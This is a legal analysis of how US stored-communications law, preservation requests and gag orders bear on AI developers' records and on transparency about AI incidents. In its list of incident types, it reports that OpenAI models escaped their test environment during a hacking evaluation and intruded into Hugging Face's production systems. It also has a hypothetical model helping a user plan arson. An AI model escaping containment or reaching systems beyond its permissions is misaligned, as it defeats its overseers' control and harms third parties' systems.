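# Delayed notice and gag orders on government demands for AI developers' records, and their effect on transparency about incidents

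## How governments demand records from AI developers, and what counts as an incident

Police and prosecutors in the United States can compel companies to hand over the messages they store for people, and judges can forbid the companies to tell anyone. The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (the Act), which investigators now use to seek what people type into chatbots. AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train and offer AI models, have promised to report serious misuse of their models and their own failures, and some statutes now require them to. A secrecy order can conflict with these promises and statutes when police are investigating an event that the developer ought to report.

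In a hypothetical case, a man spends two weeks asking a chatbot how to get into a warehouse at night and burn it down. The model refuses some of his questions and answers others. A friend hears him boasting and calls the police. A detective asks the developer to keep a copy of the man's account, then serves a warrant for his chats. A judge also signs a nondisclosure order (gag order), which for one year bars the developer from telling anyone that the warrant exists. The employees who pull the chats for the police read them for the first time and see that the model gave the man real help. They want to fix the flaw and warn other developers, whose models may share it, but it is not obvious how much they may say.

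In September 2025, in a real case similar to this one, federal investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user whom they suspected of running websites for child sexual abuse material. They knew only his online username, but he had told an undercover agent about his chats, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant identified his account by that prompt and ChatGPT's replies, and it covered names, account credentials, session histories and IP addresses for April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). It was unsealed shortly before a *Forbes* journalist reported it that October as the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) stressed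 the word "known", since similar warrants might still be under seal. Unlike the developer in the invented case, OpenAI had no failure of its own to report, because the chats had nothing to do with the crime.

### The ladder of legal process

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching a person's private papers. The Supreme Court long took a different view of papers that a person has given to a company. In 1976 it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his bank records, a principle that lawyers call the third-party doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that Congress passed the Act to protect stored messages that the Constitution might not cover.

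The Act covers only companies that offer an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service", here called providers. It separates content, which for a chatbot means prompts and replies, from non-content records, which are account data such as a name, an IP address or payment details. Section 2703 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code specifies the legal process the government must use to get each kind of record, and it generally requires the government to prove more to get more revealing records.

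| Process | What the government must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena from an agency, a grand jury or a trial | No set level of suspicion under the Act | Basic account records: name, address, session times and lengths, length and type of service, IP address, means of payment |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | "Specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | The other non-content records, as well as the basic ones |
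| Warrant | Probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime | Content, as well as everything above |

The detective in the warehouse case could get the man's name and credit card number with a subpoena, but would want a warrant for the chats. The government can also use national security letters to seek limited information about a user's identity, as Anthropic explains in its report on government requests for the second half of 2025. Subpoenas, orders, warrants and national security letters all count as demands.

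A provider that receives a 2703(d) order can promptly ask the court to cancel or narrow it if the records are unusually voluminous or complying would be an undue burden. But the government does not have to notify the user when it seeks only non-content records, or when it uses a warrant to get content from a remote computing service. In those cases the user will usually learn of the demand only if the provider tells them, so an order silencing the provider will usually keep the user from finding out.

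The Act requires a warrant for messages that an electronic communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for content of any age held by a remote computing service, the text also allows a subpoena or a 2703(d) order if the government notifies the user beforehand, though section 2705 lets the government delay that notice. If the Act covers the chatbot, a literal reading would let an agency obtain eight-month-old chats with only a subpoena.

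In practice, the requirements for obtaining content are stricter than the statute's text. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of their emails, so the government needs a warrant to obtain it. In its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2025) commits to releasing content to US authorities only with a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies.

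It is still an open question whether the Constitution requires a warrant for chats. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had used a 2703(d) order to collect 127 days of a man's phone location records, and the Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant. In June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police also conduct a search when they obtain phone location data through a geofence warrant, which covers the phones near a given place at a given time. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the Court as reaching that holding despite the third-party doctrine. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the justices left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant in the case was reasonable.

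Both rulings concern location, and as of May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal decision on whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. *Carpenter* only partly supports such an expectation. The Court gave weight to how much location records reveal, and chats can reveal at least as much. But it also relied on the point that a phone logs its position without its owner choosing to, whereas a chatbot user types every prompt. The email ruling looks like the better guide, because people also write emails deliberately and leave them with a company.

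### Preservation requests and emergencies

Under Section 2703(f), a provider must keep the records it already has for 90 days when any governmental entity asks, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. This preserves chats that a user might delete while the agency is getting a warrant. The request doesn't need a judge's approval, but the agency can't see the records until it returns with proper legal process. OpenAI warns agencies that it may not retain the records without such a request.

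The law professor Orin Kerr wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that providers copy and set aside hundreds of thousands of accounts a year for federal and state investigators, ordinarily without particularized suspicion and largely in secret. Kerr (2021) argued in *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* that this copying is a seizure, because the provider acts as the government's agent and takes away the account holder's control, and that it should ordinarily require probable cause. He would still let investigators freeze an account briefly while they draft a warrant application.

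The opposing argument is that the user keeps full use of the account and the government cannot open the copy without legal process. The Congressional Research Service notes in its overview that the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has held that compelled preservation under section 2703(f) was not an unreasonable seizure. The practice therefore continues, and Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. Such a request may be a developer's first sign that one of its users is under investigation.

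Section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces, generally forbids a provider to volunteer the content of users' communications to anyone, or their non-content records to a government. Under one exception, a provider may give a government both content and records without a subpoena or warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

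Emergency disclosure often starts with a police request. OpenAI requires police to describe the emergency, explain why they have no time to obtain legal process, and show how the data would avert the harm. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, compared with 620 requests for non-content records and 146 for content. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, and it does not depend on a request. If the developer's staff had come across the warehouse chats early and believed in good faith that someone might burn to death, they could have called the police themselves.

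Where the Act covers a developer, the general ban in section 2702 restricts publication of a user's prompts in an incident report, even if no judge has issued a gag order. The developer can describe what went wrong in its own words much more freely than it can publish the chats.

### Grand juries and sealed files

Many federal subpoenas come from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who investigate possible crimes in private and decide whether to charge anyone. Prosecutors direct most of the work. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires jurors, prosecutors and court staff to keep the proceedings secret, but it does not bind witnesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grand Jury Secrecy*, courts have recognized that prosecutors may ask but not require a witness to keep a subpoena secret, although a handful of courts would allow an order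 of silence in rare cases of compelling need. A developer that receives a grand jury subpoena can therefore ordinarily disclose it, unless the government obtains a separate order.

When a court seals a warrant or subpoena, it keeps the document out of its public file. Sealing does not stop the company from disclosing the demand, so investigators who want full secrecy also need a nondisclosure order.

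### Two kinds of transparency

People use the word "transparency" for two largely unrelated things. Transparency about demands covers who asked a company for data, how often, and what the company handed over. Developers provide it mainly through demand reports, the periodic counts that are the source of the OpenAI and Anthropic figures above. Transparency about incidents covers what went wrong. Knowing that OpenAI received 146 requests for content in half a year doesn't tell a reader whether ChatGPT helped anyone commit a crime.

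Grand jury secrecy can cover a demand for records without covering the records themselves. The Congressional Research Service explains that a company cannot refuse a regulator's request for its records on an event merely because a grand jury has subpoenaed the same records. But if the regulator asks for those records as "documents subpoenaed by the grand jury", secrecy can apply, because the answer may disclose what the grand jury is looking at.

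In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system, or someone using or attacking it, caused or nearly caused serious harm. An incident report is an account of an incident given to the public, a regulator or other developers. There are three types of incident, and the government has a different interest in each.

The warehouse plot is an example of **misuse by a user**. The allegation in a Florida lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University would also count. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A crime does not become an incident just because the suspect's chats are evidence. Prosecutors in the Los Angeles Palisades fire case allege that the defendant asked ChatGPT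 whether a person is at fault for a fire started by a cigarette. If the defendant's use of ChatGPT went no further, the chatbot did no harm.

An incident can be a failure of the developer's own model. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their restricted environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the intrusion to about July 11. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without naming a culprit, and OpenAI attributed it to its own models on July 21. No outside user had planned the intrusion, and OpenAI's own records contained most of the explanation.

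**A theft or breach at the developer** is an incident in which the developer is the victim. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. Thefts of a model or of users' data would also belong in this category.

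A government can demand records about an incident without hiding the demand or the incident. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (October 2026) that after the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for details of its model security and announced the subpoena himself. By then the public knew about both the incident and the investigation.

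The warehouse case is harder. The staff found the flaw only because they were answering a secret warrant, and a description detailed enough to help other developers might also let the man recognize his own chats and guess who had been reading them. The case raises the question of when secrecy about a demand, which the law allows to protect an investigation, also hides information about an incident.

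## Whose records are demanded, and when the Stored Communications Act applies

In the warehouse case, the police want a user's chats, which the developer holds. Investigators looking into the same plot could also ask the developer for its own records, such as test results on how often the model helps with break-ins, or emails in which staff discussed the flaw. Or they could go to the cloud company that stores the developer's files, in which case the developer is the customer who isn't told. The Act lets a judge impose a gag order when the government seeks a user's records from a provider, or a developer's records from its cloud host, but generally not when the government asks the developer for the developer's own records.

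For example, the ChatGPT logs of the person who carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are a user's records. The model security details that California's attorney general subpoenaed from OpenAI are mostly the company's own records.

### Is a chatbot a provider?

Congress wrote the Act for email and for companies that rented out time on large computers, so its definitions fit a chatbot only roughly. An electronic communication service gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services by means of an electronic communications system". A company can be both, and it can be a provider for some of the messages it holds but not for others.

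A chat fits the remote computing definition quite well. The user sends text to a distant computer, which processes it, returns a result and usually saves both. Section 2702 of the U.S. Code chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent in. That phrase fairly describes a model's reply, though it was written in 1986 without such replies in mind.

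The definition of an electronic communication service is harder to apply to an AI developer, because the user isn't writing to another person. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become a provider of such a service just by receiving passengers' details through its website. JetBlue was the recipient of those messages and did not carry them for anyone. A developer could argue that it, too, is only the recipient of its users' messages.

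Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, use the legislative history to argue that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication even if no second person is involved. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, agrees. She points out that courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than twenty years, and have counted search queries and web forms as contents. These cases are good evidence that a prompt is a communication, but weaker evidence that the company receiving it is a provider, the point in dispute in the JetBlue case. For a gag order, the developer needs to meet only one of the Act's two definitions of a provider, and it will often meet the one for remote computing.

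An API call is a prompt that another company's software sends to the model. Suppose a therapy app sends its users' messages to a developer this way. The developer is processing data for a client, which is close to what Congress had in mind for remote computing, so the Act probably applies. But any notice the Act requires goes to the "subscriber or customer", which here is the app company, so the person who typed the messages might not be told even if the government gave notice properly. A remote computing service must also be open to the public, so a model that a developer runs for a single client might not qualify.

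An agent is a model that takes actions for a user, such as logging in to a travel site, reading the user's email and writing to a hotel. When it writes to the hotel, the developer helps carry a message between two parties, so the JetBlue objection is much weaker. The hotel has the message, the email company has the emails, and the developer may have a log of both. Investigators can therefore pick whichever company is easiest to approach, and a gag order on one company doesn't bind the others.

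Lawyers on the panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought many chatbots are probably both kinds of provider covered by the Stored Communications Act. They also warned that a user who relies on layers of agents and third-party plug-ins could lose a reasonable expectation of privacy, because so many companies may see the data. The Act would then matter more to that user, because its warrant rule does not depend on the Fourth Amendment.

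Other commentators mostly agree that the Act covers chatbots. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI with Google, Meta and Verizon as a provider under the 1986 law. The federal government seems to agree. The agent who applied for the 2025 warrant to OpenAI cited section 2703 as his authority, though his affidavit did not specify which kind of provider he considered OpenAI to be. Pfefferkorn reads the citation as something like a concession that the Act applies, but she says he may have copied his usual wording for email warrants. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

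The Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision that directly addresses whether a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected electronic communication.

### Companies that use chats for their own purposes

The most serious argument against coverage is that developers may use chats for more than storage and processing. Section 2702 protects content at a remote computing service only if the company holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and the customer has not authorized the company to access the content for any other service. Section 2703 applies the same condition to government demands. A developer that trains its next model on chats, or uses them to choose advertisements, arguably does not meet this condition.

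The California Court of Appeal accepted this argument against Snap and Meta in *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024). Prosecutors had charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel. Pina's lawyers subpoenaed the companies for Samuel's messages and posts, hoping to show that Samuel was violent, and the companies replied that the Act forbade them to hand over content. The court ruled for Pina but ordered the companies to send the material first to the trial judge, who would decide what the defense could see.

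The court easily resolved the remote computing question because Snap and Meta conceded that they did not hold the content solely for storage or processing, and that their terms let them use it for their own business. On electronic communication services, the court relied on the definition of "electronic storage", which covers temporary storage on the way to delivery and storage "for purposes of backup protection". Since the companies also kept the messages for their own profit, the court held that the Act did not protect the messages.

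This part of the ruling is open to challenge. The word "solely" appears in the remote computing rule but not in the definition of electronic storage, so a message a company keeps partly as a backup would seem to qualify as being in electronic storage. Snap made a similar argument in asking the California Supreme Court to take the case, and said the ruling conflicts with decisions of two federal appeals courts. ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued that the Act protects communications even if the provider also uses them for its own business, and that California's electronic privacy statute would not adequately replace that protection. EFF, a digital rights group, called the ruling dangerous because the Act is one of the few federal privacy laws. A Lawfare analysis stressed that Congress tried in 1986 to define providers and data broadly so that the law would last.

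The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024, and the parties finished their written arguments in January 2025. As of July 2026, *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a summary by the Los Angeles appellate law firm GMSR, listed no oral argument or decision. While review is pending, other California courts may treat the 2024 opinion as persuasive but don't have to follow it. Federal courts, which issue the gag orders in federal investigations, would not have to follow even the California Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute.

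If they did adopt the reasoning, it would easily apply to AI developers. Snap's terms allowed it to analyze content to improve its services and develop new ones, and training on chats is a similar use. Protection might then depend on a user's settings, since a user who had opted out of training would have a stronger claim to it than one who hadn't. A business customer whose contract forbade training would have a stronger claim still.

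Safety monitoring is harder to classify. Developers scan chats for misuse, and people sometimes read the ones that the software flags. This could count as part of providing the service or as a separate purpose. Snap warned the California Court of Appeal that a strict reading would make it harder for companies to find and report wrongdoing, but the court replied that Snap had not explained how. If a court treated monitoring as a separate purpose, a developer's users would lose the Act's protection because the developer looked for incidents. A better reading would treat monitoring as part of running the service, because section 2702 is written on the assumption that providers will protect their own systems.

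Recent rulings on chatbot logs came from copyright suits against OpenAI and did not decide whether the government needs a warrant to obtain them. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In January 2026, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls are wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to a company that kept them in the ordinary course of business. That reasoning is close to the third-party doctrine, and prosecutors may quote it, although he was weighing privacy in a civil case.

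### What happens to gag orders if the Act does not apply

Section 2705(b) lets a court gag only a provider. If a developer isn't a provider for its users' chats, a judge can't use that section to stop it from telling a user, or anyone else, about a warrant for those chats. Prosecutors would need some other authority. The ban in section 2702 wouldn't apply either, so the developer in the warehouse case could quote the chats in an incident report, subject to its privacy policy, contracts and other privacy laws. The reading of the Act that protects users' privacy least would therefore give developers the most freedom to report incidents.

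Even the reasoning in *Snap* might not exempt AI developers from gag orders under section 2705(b). The "solely" condition limits which content the Act protects, but it does not appear in that section or in the rules on non-content records. A prosecutor could concede that the chats are unprotected and still argue that the developer is a provider, at least for account records, and that a court may therefore order it not to disclose the demand. The California judges had no reason to consider this argument, because Pina was seeking evidence and nobody had asked for secrecy.

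For now, a developer that receives a gag order with a warrant for chats has to assume the order is valid. It can argue in court that the Stored Communications Act doesn't apply, but it can't test that argument by ignoring the order. It also has a reason not to make the argument, since winning would weaken its users' protection against subpoenas.

### What a provider may reveal without a gag order

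Section 2702's ban on voluntarily disclosing users' content applies with or without a gag order. It covers disclosure to other AI developers, journalists and researchers as well as to the police. Users can sue over violations, but a company that relied in good faith on a court order has a defense.

The Act defines "contents" to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so a close paraphrase of one person's chat could also be a problem. A developer takes less risk if it describes the model's behavior in general terms, for example by reporting that the model gave advice on disabling alarms to users who posed as locksmiths.

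None of the statute's exceptions for content is for incident reports, but several could help a developer after an incident.

| Exception | What it could allow |
|---|---|
| Consent of the sender or the intended recipient | Publishing chats that the user has agreed to release |
| Disclosure necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's "rights or property" | Sharing a thief's prompts with a security firm after a breach |
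| Content that the provider obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime | Telling the police about a plot that staff came across by chance |
| Emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | Warning a government agency without waiting for a warrant |
| Report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | Passing on child sexual abuse material |

A developer that builds software to search chats for violent plans will have trouble arguing that it found them by accident, as the exception for inadvertent discovery requires. The "rights or property" exception fits a theft from the developer better than it fits the warehouse plot, which endangered somebody else's building. Even if fixing its own model protects the developer's property, that doesn't require sending the man's chats to a competitor.

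Consent may be more useful. In a 1986 report on the legislation, which the California Court of Appeal quotes, a House committee said that users could give implied consent by using a service whose rules spell out when it will disclose their messages. A developer could therefore write into its terms that it may publish the chats of people who misuse its models. It is uncertain whether judges would accept a clause that few users read, and they would probably want it to be specific. Courts also have a reason to be wary of the JetBlue argument. If the developer is the "intended recipient" of a prompt, it could perhaps consent to disclosure by itself, and the ban would then barely restrict chatbot developers.

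The Act bans providers from disclosing non-content records only to governments, so it does not stop them from giving those records to a private company. After an attack, a developer could send the attacker's IP address to a competitor, but would need a subpoena, the user's consent or another exception before sending it to a state regulator. Congress wrote the rule this way because it was worried about the government building files on people without legal process. The rule is awkward for incident reporting because the regulator is often the body that most needs the details.

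A state law that requires developers to report incidents probably can't change this, since federal law prevails where the two conflict. The developer can file a report that leaves out the user's identity and words, and the agency can then serve legal process for the rest.

### When the government wants the developer's own records

A developer's test results, safety policies and internal emails about a model are not records of a subscriber or customer, so the government doesn't need section 2703 to demand them. It can use an ordinary subpoena, or a search warrant if it expects the company to destroy evidence.

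That difference also removes the power to gag under section 2705(b), which is available to a government agency "acting under section 2703". Although the section allows orders against providers, OpenAI is a provider only in relation to the people who use its service. When a grand jury subpoenas OpenAI's evaluation of a model's hacking skills, the demand involves nobody's account, so there is no user to hide it from.

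It is less clear whether the Act covers safety logs, because many of them are about users. Suppose the developer's software flagged the warehouse chats, and an employee wrote a note on the man's account. The note is the company's work, but it repeats what he typed and pertains to a customer. Investigators could reasonably ask for it under section 2703 and seek a gag order with it. If they also wanted the company's policy on arson, they would need a different legal power to demand it, and the gag order shouldn't cover that part. A developer that receives one demand for both kinds of record has good reason to ask the prosecutor to split it.

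The Act may also apply to a developer's staff email. In 2003 a federal appeals court treated the insurer Nationwide as the provider of its own employees' email system. On that view, investigators who suspect a particular employee could try to use section 2703 against the employer and ask a judge to bar the employer from telling the employee. Because such an order would protect an investigation of the employee, it would be a poor basis for hiding a failure of the company's model.

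A developer can ordinarily publish its test results even after a grand jury has subpoenaed them, because Rule 6(e) imposes grand jury secrecy only on the people it lists. The list does not include witnesses, such as a company that receives a subpoena or the employee who appears with its files.

In the same investigation, the grand jury might also subpoena a user's name and payment details from the developer. Because that subpoena falls under section 2703, prosecutors can ask a judge for a gag order under section 2705(b). If the judge grants it, the developer could disclose the first subpoena but not the second.

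National security letters can still carry their own nondisclosure requirements, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also be secret. Pervaiz (2026) notes in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the Act's definitions of a provider still shape Section 702 of FISA, which authorizes surveillance of foreigners abroad with the help of US companies. A ruling that chatbots fall outside those definitions could therefore affect intelligence surveillance as well as ordinary police work.

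Some states bind grand jury witnesses to secrecy, but the Constitution limits such laws. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida statute to the extent that it stopped a witness from disclosing his own testimony after the grand jury's term had ended. Prosecutors can also ask a court to order silence under the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789 that lets judges issue orders in support of their jurisdiction. They would have to explain why a judge should use it to impose secrecy that Rule 6(e) appears to forbid. An employee who tips off a suspect to undermine an investigation risks a charge of obstruction of justice even without a gag order.

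### When the government goes to the cloud host

AI developers keep much of their data on other companies' computers. When the government demands that data from a cloud host, the developer is in the position a chatbot user is normally in. If the government has a warrant, it does not have to notify the developer, and a court can forbid the host from telling the developer.

The Act applies more clearly to a cloud host than to a chatbot. The host sells storage and processing, and business contracts usually forbid it to use customers' files for anything else, so the business-model argument against applying the Act has little force. Investigators could therefore secretly demand a developer's internal emails from its cloud host, although they could not have used the Act to gag the developer if they had asked it for the emails directly.

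Microsoft sued the Justice Department over this in April 2016. It said that federal courts had issued nearly 2,600 secrecy orders against it in the previous 18 months, and that more than two-thirds had no end date. It argued that customers would have noticed a search when they kept their papers in their own offices, and that they should still learn of searches after moving their records to the cloud. The suit claimed that section 2705(b) violated the First Amendment by restricting what Microsoft could say, and the Fourth by keeping searches secret from the people searched.

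In February 2017 Judge James Robart let Microsoft's First Amendment claim proceed. He dismissed its Fourth Amendment claim because Microsoft could not assert its customers' rights for them. Customers can't assert those rights either while they don't know about the search. In October 2017 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to justify each secrecy order individually and, in most cases, to limit it to a year. Microsoft then dropped the suit, before any final ruling on the statute.

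That December the department's computer crime section issued guidance titled *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers*. It tells prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company rather than its cloud host, if that is practical and will not compromise the investigation. They can first ask the host to preserve the data while they talk to someone suitable at the company, such as its general counsel. They may go straight to the host if they can trust no one at the company, for example because its leaders are suspects or the whole business is a front for crime.

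The guidance should usually lead prosecutors to contact a large AI developer's lawyers. A developer that was the victim of a theft would be an obvious partner for investigators. The exception is more likely to matter if prosecutors suspect senior staff of hiding a failure, because a warning could lead them to destroy evidence. The guidance is internal policy, so a developer can't enforce it in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors.

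A gag order on a cloud host binds only the host, so the developer can still report an incident and publish whatever it knows from its own logs. But its report on government demands will leave out the demand to the host, because the developer doesn't know about it.

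## Delayed notice and nondisclosure orders in the text of the Act

Section 2705 of the Act allows two kinds of secrecy. Subsection (a) lets the government delay notice that it must give the user, while subsection (b) lets a judge forbid the provider to tell anyone about a demand. The two are easy to confuse because the whole section is headed "Delayed notice" and the Justice Department also describes gag orders as a way to "delay notice", but the user may never receive notice, even after a gag order ends. Congress wrote both subsections in 1986, and the official text in the U.S. Code lists no amendment to either since.

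### How the government delays its own notice

Subsection (a) matters only when an agency must give the user advance notice, which happens when it uses a subpoena or a 2703(d) order instead of a warrant to get content from a remote computing service. The notice gives the user a chance to ask a court to stop the demand. The court must cancel the demand if it finds no reason to believe that the content is relevant to a legitimate investigation. If the agency delays the notice, the provider will usually have handed over the content before the user can object.

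An agency that applies for a 2703(d) order can ask to delay notice in the same application. The judge must grant the delay on finding "reason to believe" that notice "may have an adverse result". An agency that uses a grand jury subpoena, or a subpoena it issues under its own statutory powers, can delay notice without a judge's approval if a supervisor certifies in writing that there is reason to believe notice may have an adverse result. The agency keeps a copy of the certification. The supervisor must be the agent in charge of a headquarters or regional office, the chief prosecutor, or the immediate deputy of either.

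The Act lists five adverse results:

- danger to someone's life or physical safety
- flight from prosecution
- destruction of evidence, or tampering with it
- intimidation of potential witnesses
- any other serious jeopardy to an investigation, or undue delay of a trial

The last item is broad enough to cover most reasons an investigator might have for secrecy. In the warehouse case, the man might threaten the friend who called the police, or throw away the tools he had bought. He could not destroy the developer's copy of his chats, because the detective had already asked the developer to preserve it. The Sixth Circuit's *Warshak v. United States* (2007), which the full court later vacated on other grounds, describes preservation requests as a tool for cases in which an agency owes the user notice but fears that he will delete the evidence. An agency that has made such a request should therefore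 have to point to other evidence at risk.

Prosecutors can also demand content with a trial subpoena, an option that Congress added to section 2703 in 1988. Congress did not add trial subpoenas to section 2705(a), so on a literal reading an agency that uses one cannot delay the notice.

A delay lasts up to 90 days. The agency can get extensions of up to 90 days each, and the Act does not limit their number. Extensions must be "in accordance with subsection (b)", the subsection on gag orders. This requirement is hard to apply because subsection (b) has no procedure for written certifications. It does have a stricter standard, so an agency seeking an extension might have to show that notice will do harm, not just that it may.

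When the delay ends, the agency must deliver or mail the user a copy of the demand with an explanation. The explanation must describe the investigation "with reasonable specificity", give the date the agency requested or received the data, and identify who approved the delay and which provision allowed it.

### How a judge silences the provider

Under subsection (b), the government can ask a court to order a provider "not to notify any other person" of the existence of a demand. The court must issue the order if it finds reason to believe that notice "will" lead to one of the same five results. It has more freedom over how long the order lasts, which is "for such period as the court deems appropriate".

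"Any other person" includes the user, journalists, regulators and other AI developers. The Act contains one express exception, which Congress added in 2018. If the government demands the content of a foreign user's communications, the provider may tell that user's own government, as long as that government has a suitable data agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights.

A gag order under subsection (b) can cover only a warrant, a subpoena or a court order, so it cannot cover a preservation request. CCIPS, the Justice Department's computer crime section, once published a model preservation letter for prosecutors, in which the provider is merely asked not to disclose the request. Although few developers would want to warn a possible arsonist, section 2705 would therefore not have stopped the developer in the warehouse case from telling the man that the police wanted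 his chats saved.

| | Delayed notice, 2705(a) | Nondisclosure order, 2705(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps quiet | The government | The provider |
| Who decides | A judge for a 2703(d) order; a senior agent or prosecutor for a subpoena | A judge |
| Standard | Reason to believe that notice "may" have an adverse result | Reason to believe that notice "will" have one |
| Length | Up to 90 days, with extensions of up to 90 days each | Whatever the court considers appropriate |
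| At expiry | The government must send the user the demand and an explanation | The provider may tell the user, but nobody has to |

The Department of Justice's *Supplemental Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders* (2022) notes the contrast between "may" and "will" in a footnote. A lower standard for delayed notice makes sense because the agency does not restrict anyone else's speech and must eventually tell the user. A gag order stops a company from speaking about its own dealings with the government, and it can last much longer.

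In the warehouse case, a prosecutor could easily show that the man may threaten his friend. To show reason to believe that he will, the prosecutor should need something more, such as an earlier threat. But the judge needs only a "reason to believe", not certainty, so the practical difference can be small.

The Department of Justice's paperwork has sometimes further blurred the distinction between "may" and "will". The CCIPS model application asks for a gag order on the ground that disclosure "could seriously jeopardize" the investigation, which is closer to "may". The department's current manual keeps the 2017 rule that prosecutors must justify each order individually, but adds that general reasons will frequently be enough when a first gag order accompanies a subpoena for basic account records and the investigation is still secret. By the time prosecutors seek a search warrant, they are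 supposed to give more specific facts if they have them.

### When nobody has to tell the user

The Act does not require the government to notify the user when it obtains content with a warrant or demands non-content records. Because OpenAI insists on a warrant for content, these two situations cover nearly everything that US investigators can compel from it. The 2025 warrant for a ChatGPT user's data is an example. According to Stanford CIS (2026), the agent's affidavit cited section 2703(b)(1)(A), which lets the government use a warrant to obtain content "without required notice".

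The provider is normally free to tell the user anyway. As deputy attorney general, Rosenstein (2017) told federal prosecutors in *Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b)* that the Act "does not by default forbid a provider from notifying anyone". In *In re Sealed Case* (2025), the D.C. Circuit described government demands under the Act as "presumptively public" for the same reason.

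A gag order bars the provider from telling the user about the demand, which usually leaves the provider as the only party able to object. After the ChatGPT warrant, Pfefferkorn asked whether OpenAI would move to quash a demand when a gag order kept the user from doing so, and whether it had ever fought to have a gag order lifted.

Once the order expires, the provider may disclose the demand, but the Act doesn't require it to. The government must notify the user only when a delay under subsection (a) ends, so the order's expiry doesn't require it to disclose the demand either. If the provider loses track of the order or decides that telling the user isn't worth the trouble, the user may never find out. A user who faces charges will probably learn of the demand from the evidence against him, but a user whom investigators cleared might not.

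In late 2022 the Justice Department served Pinterest with a grand jury subpoena for the session times, IP addresses and other account records of Kelsie Kimberlin, a singer and journalist, and a judge barred Pinterest from disclosing it. The order expired in November 2024, after at least one extension. Kimberlin learned of the subpoena only because Pinterest chose to tell her two days later. The Act did not require Pinterest or the government to notify her.

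Pinterest also sent her the court's extension order, which listed twelve other subpoenas from the same investigation. Kimberlin suspected that they concerned her accounts elsewhere and asked a judge to unseal the subpoenas. In *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted her request only for the Pinterest subpoena, which she already had. Chief Judge James Boasberg explained that grand jury secrecy is separate from a gag order and continues after the order ends. If the other subpoenas did concern her, she would have to rely on those companies to notify her.

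### Why delayed notice is now little used

Investigators have needed delayed notice much less since a case about Steven Warshak, whose company sold the herbal supplement Enzyte. In October 2004 the government asked his email provider, NuVox, to preserve his messages, including future ones. It then obtained about 27,000 emails without a warrant, using a subpoena in January 2005 and a 2703(d) order that May.

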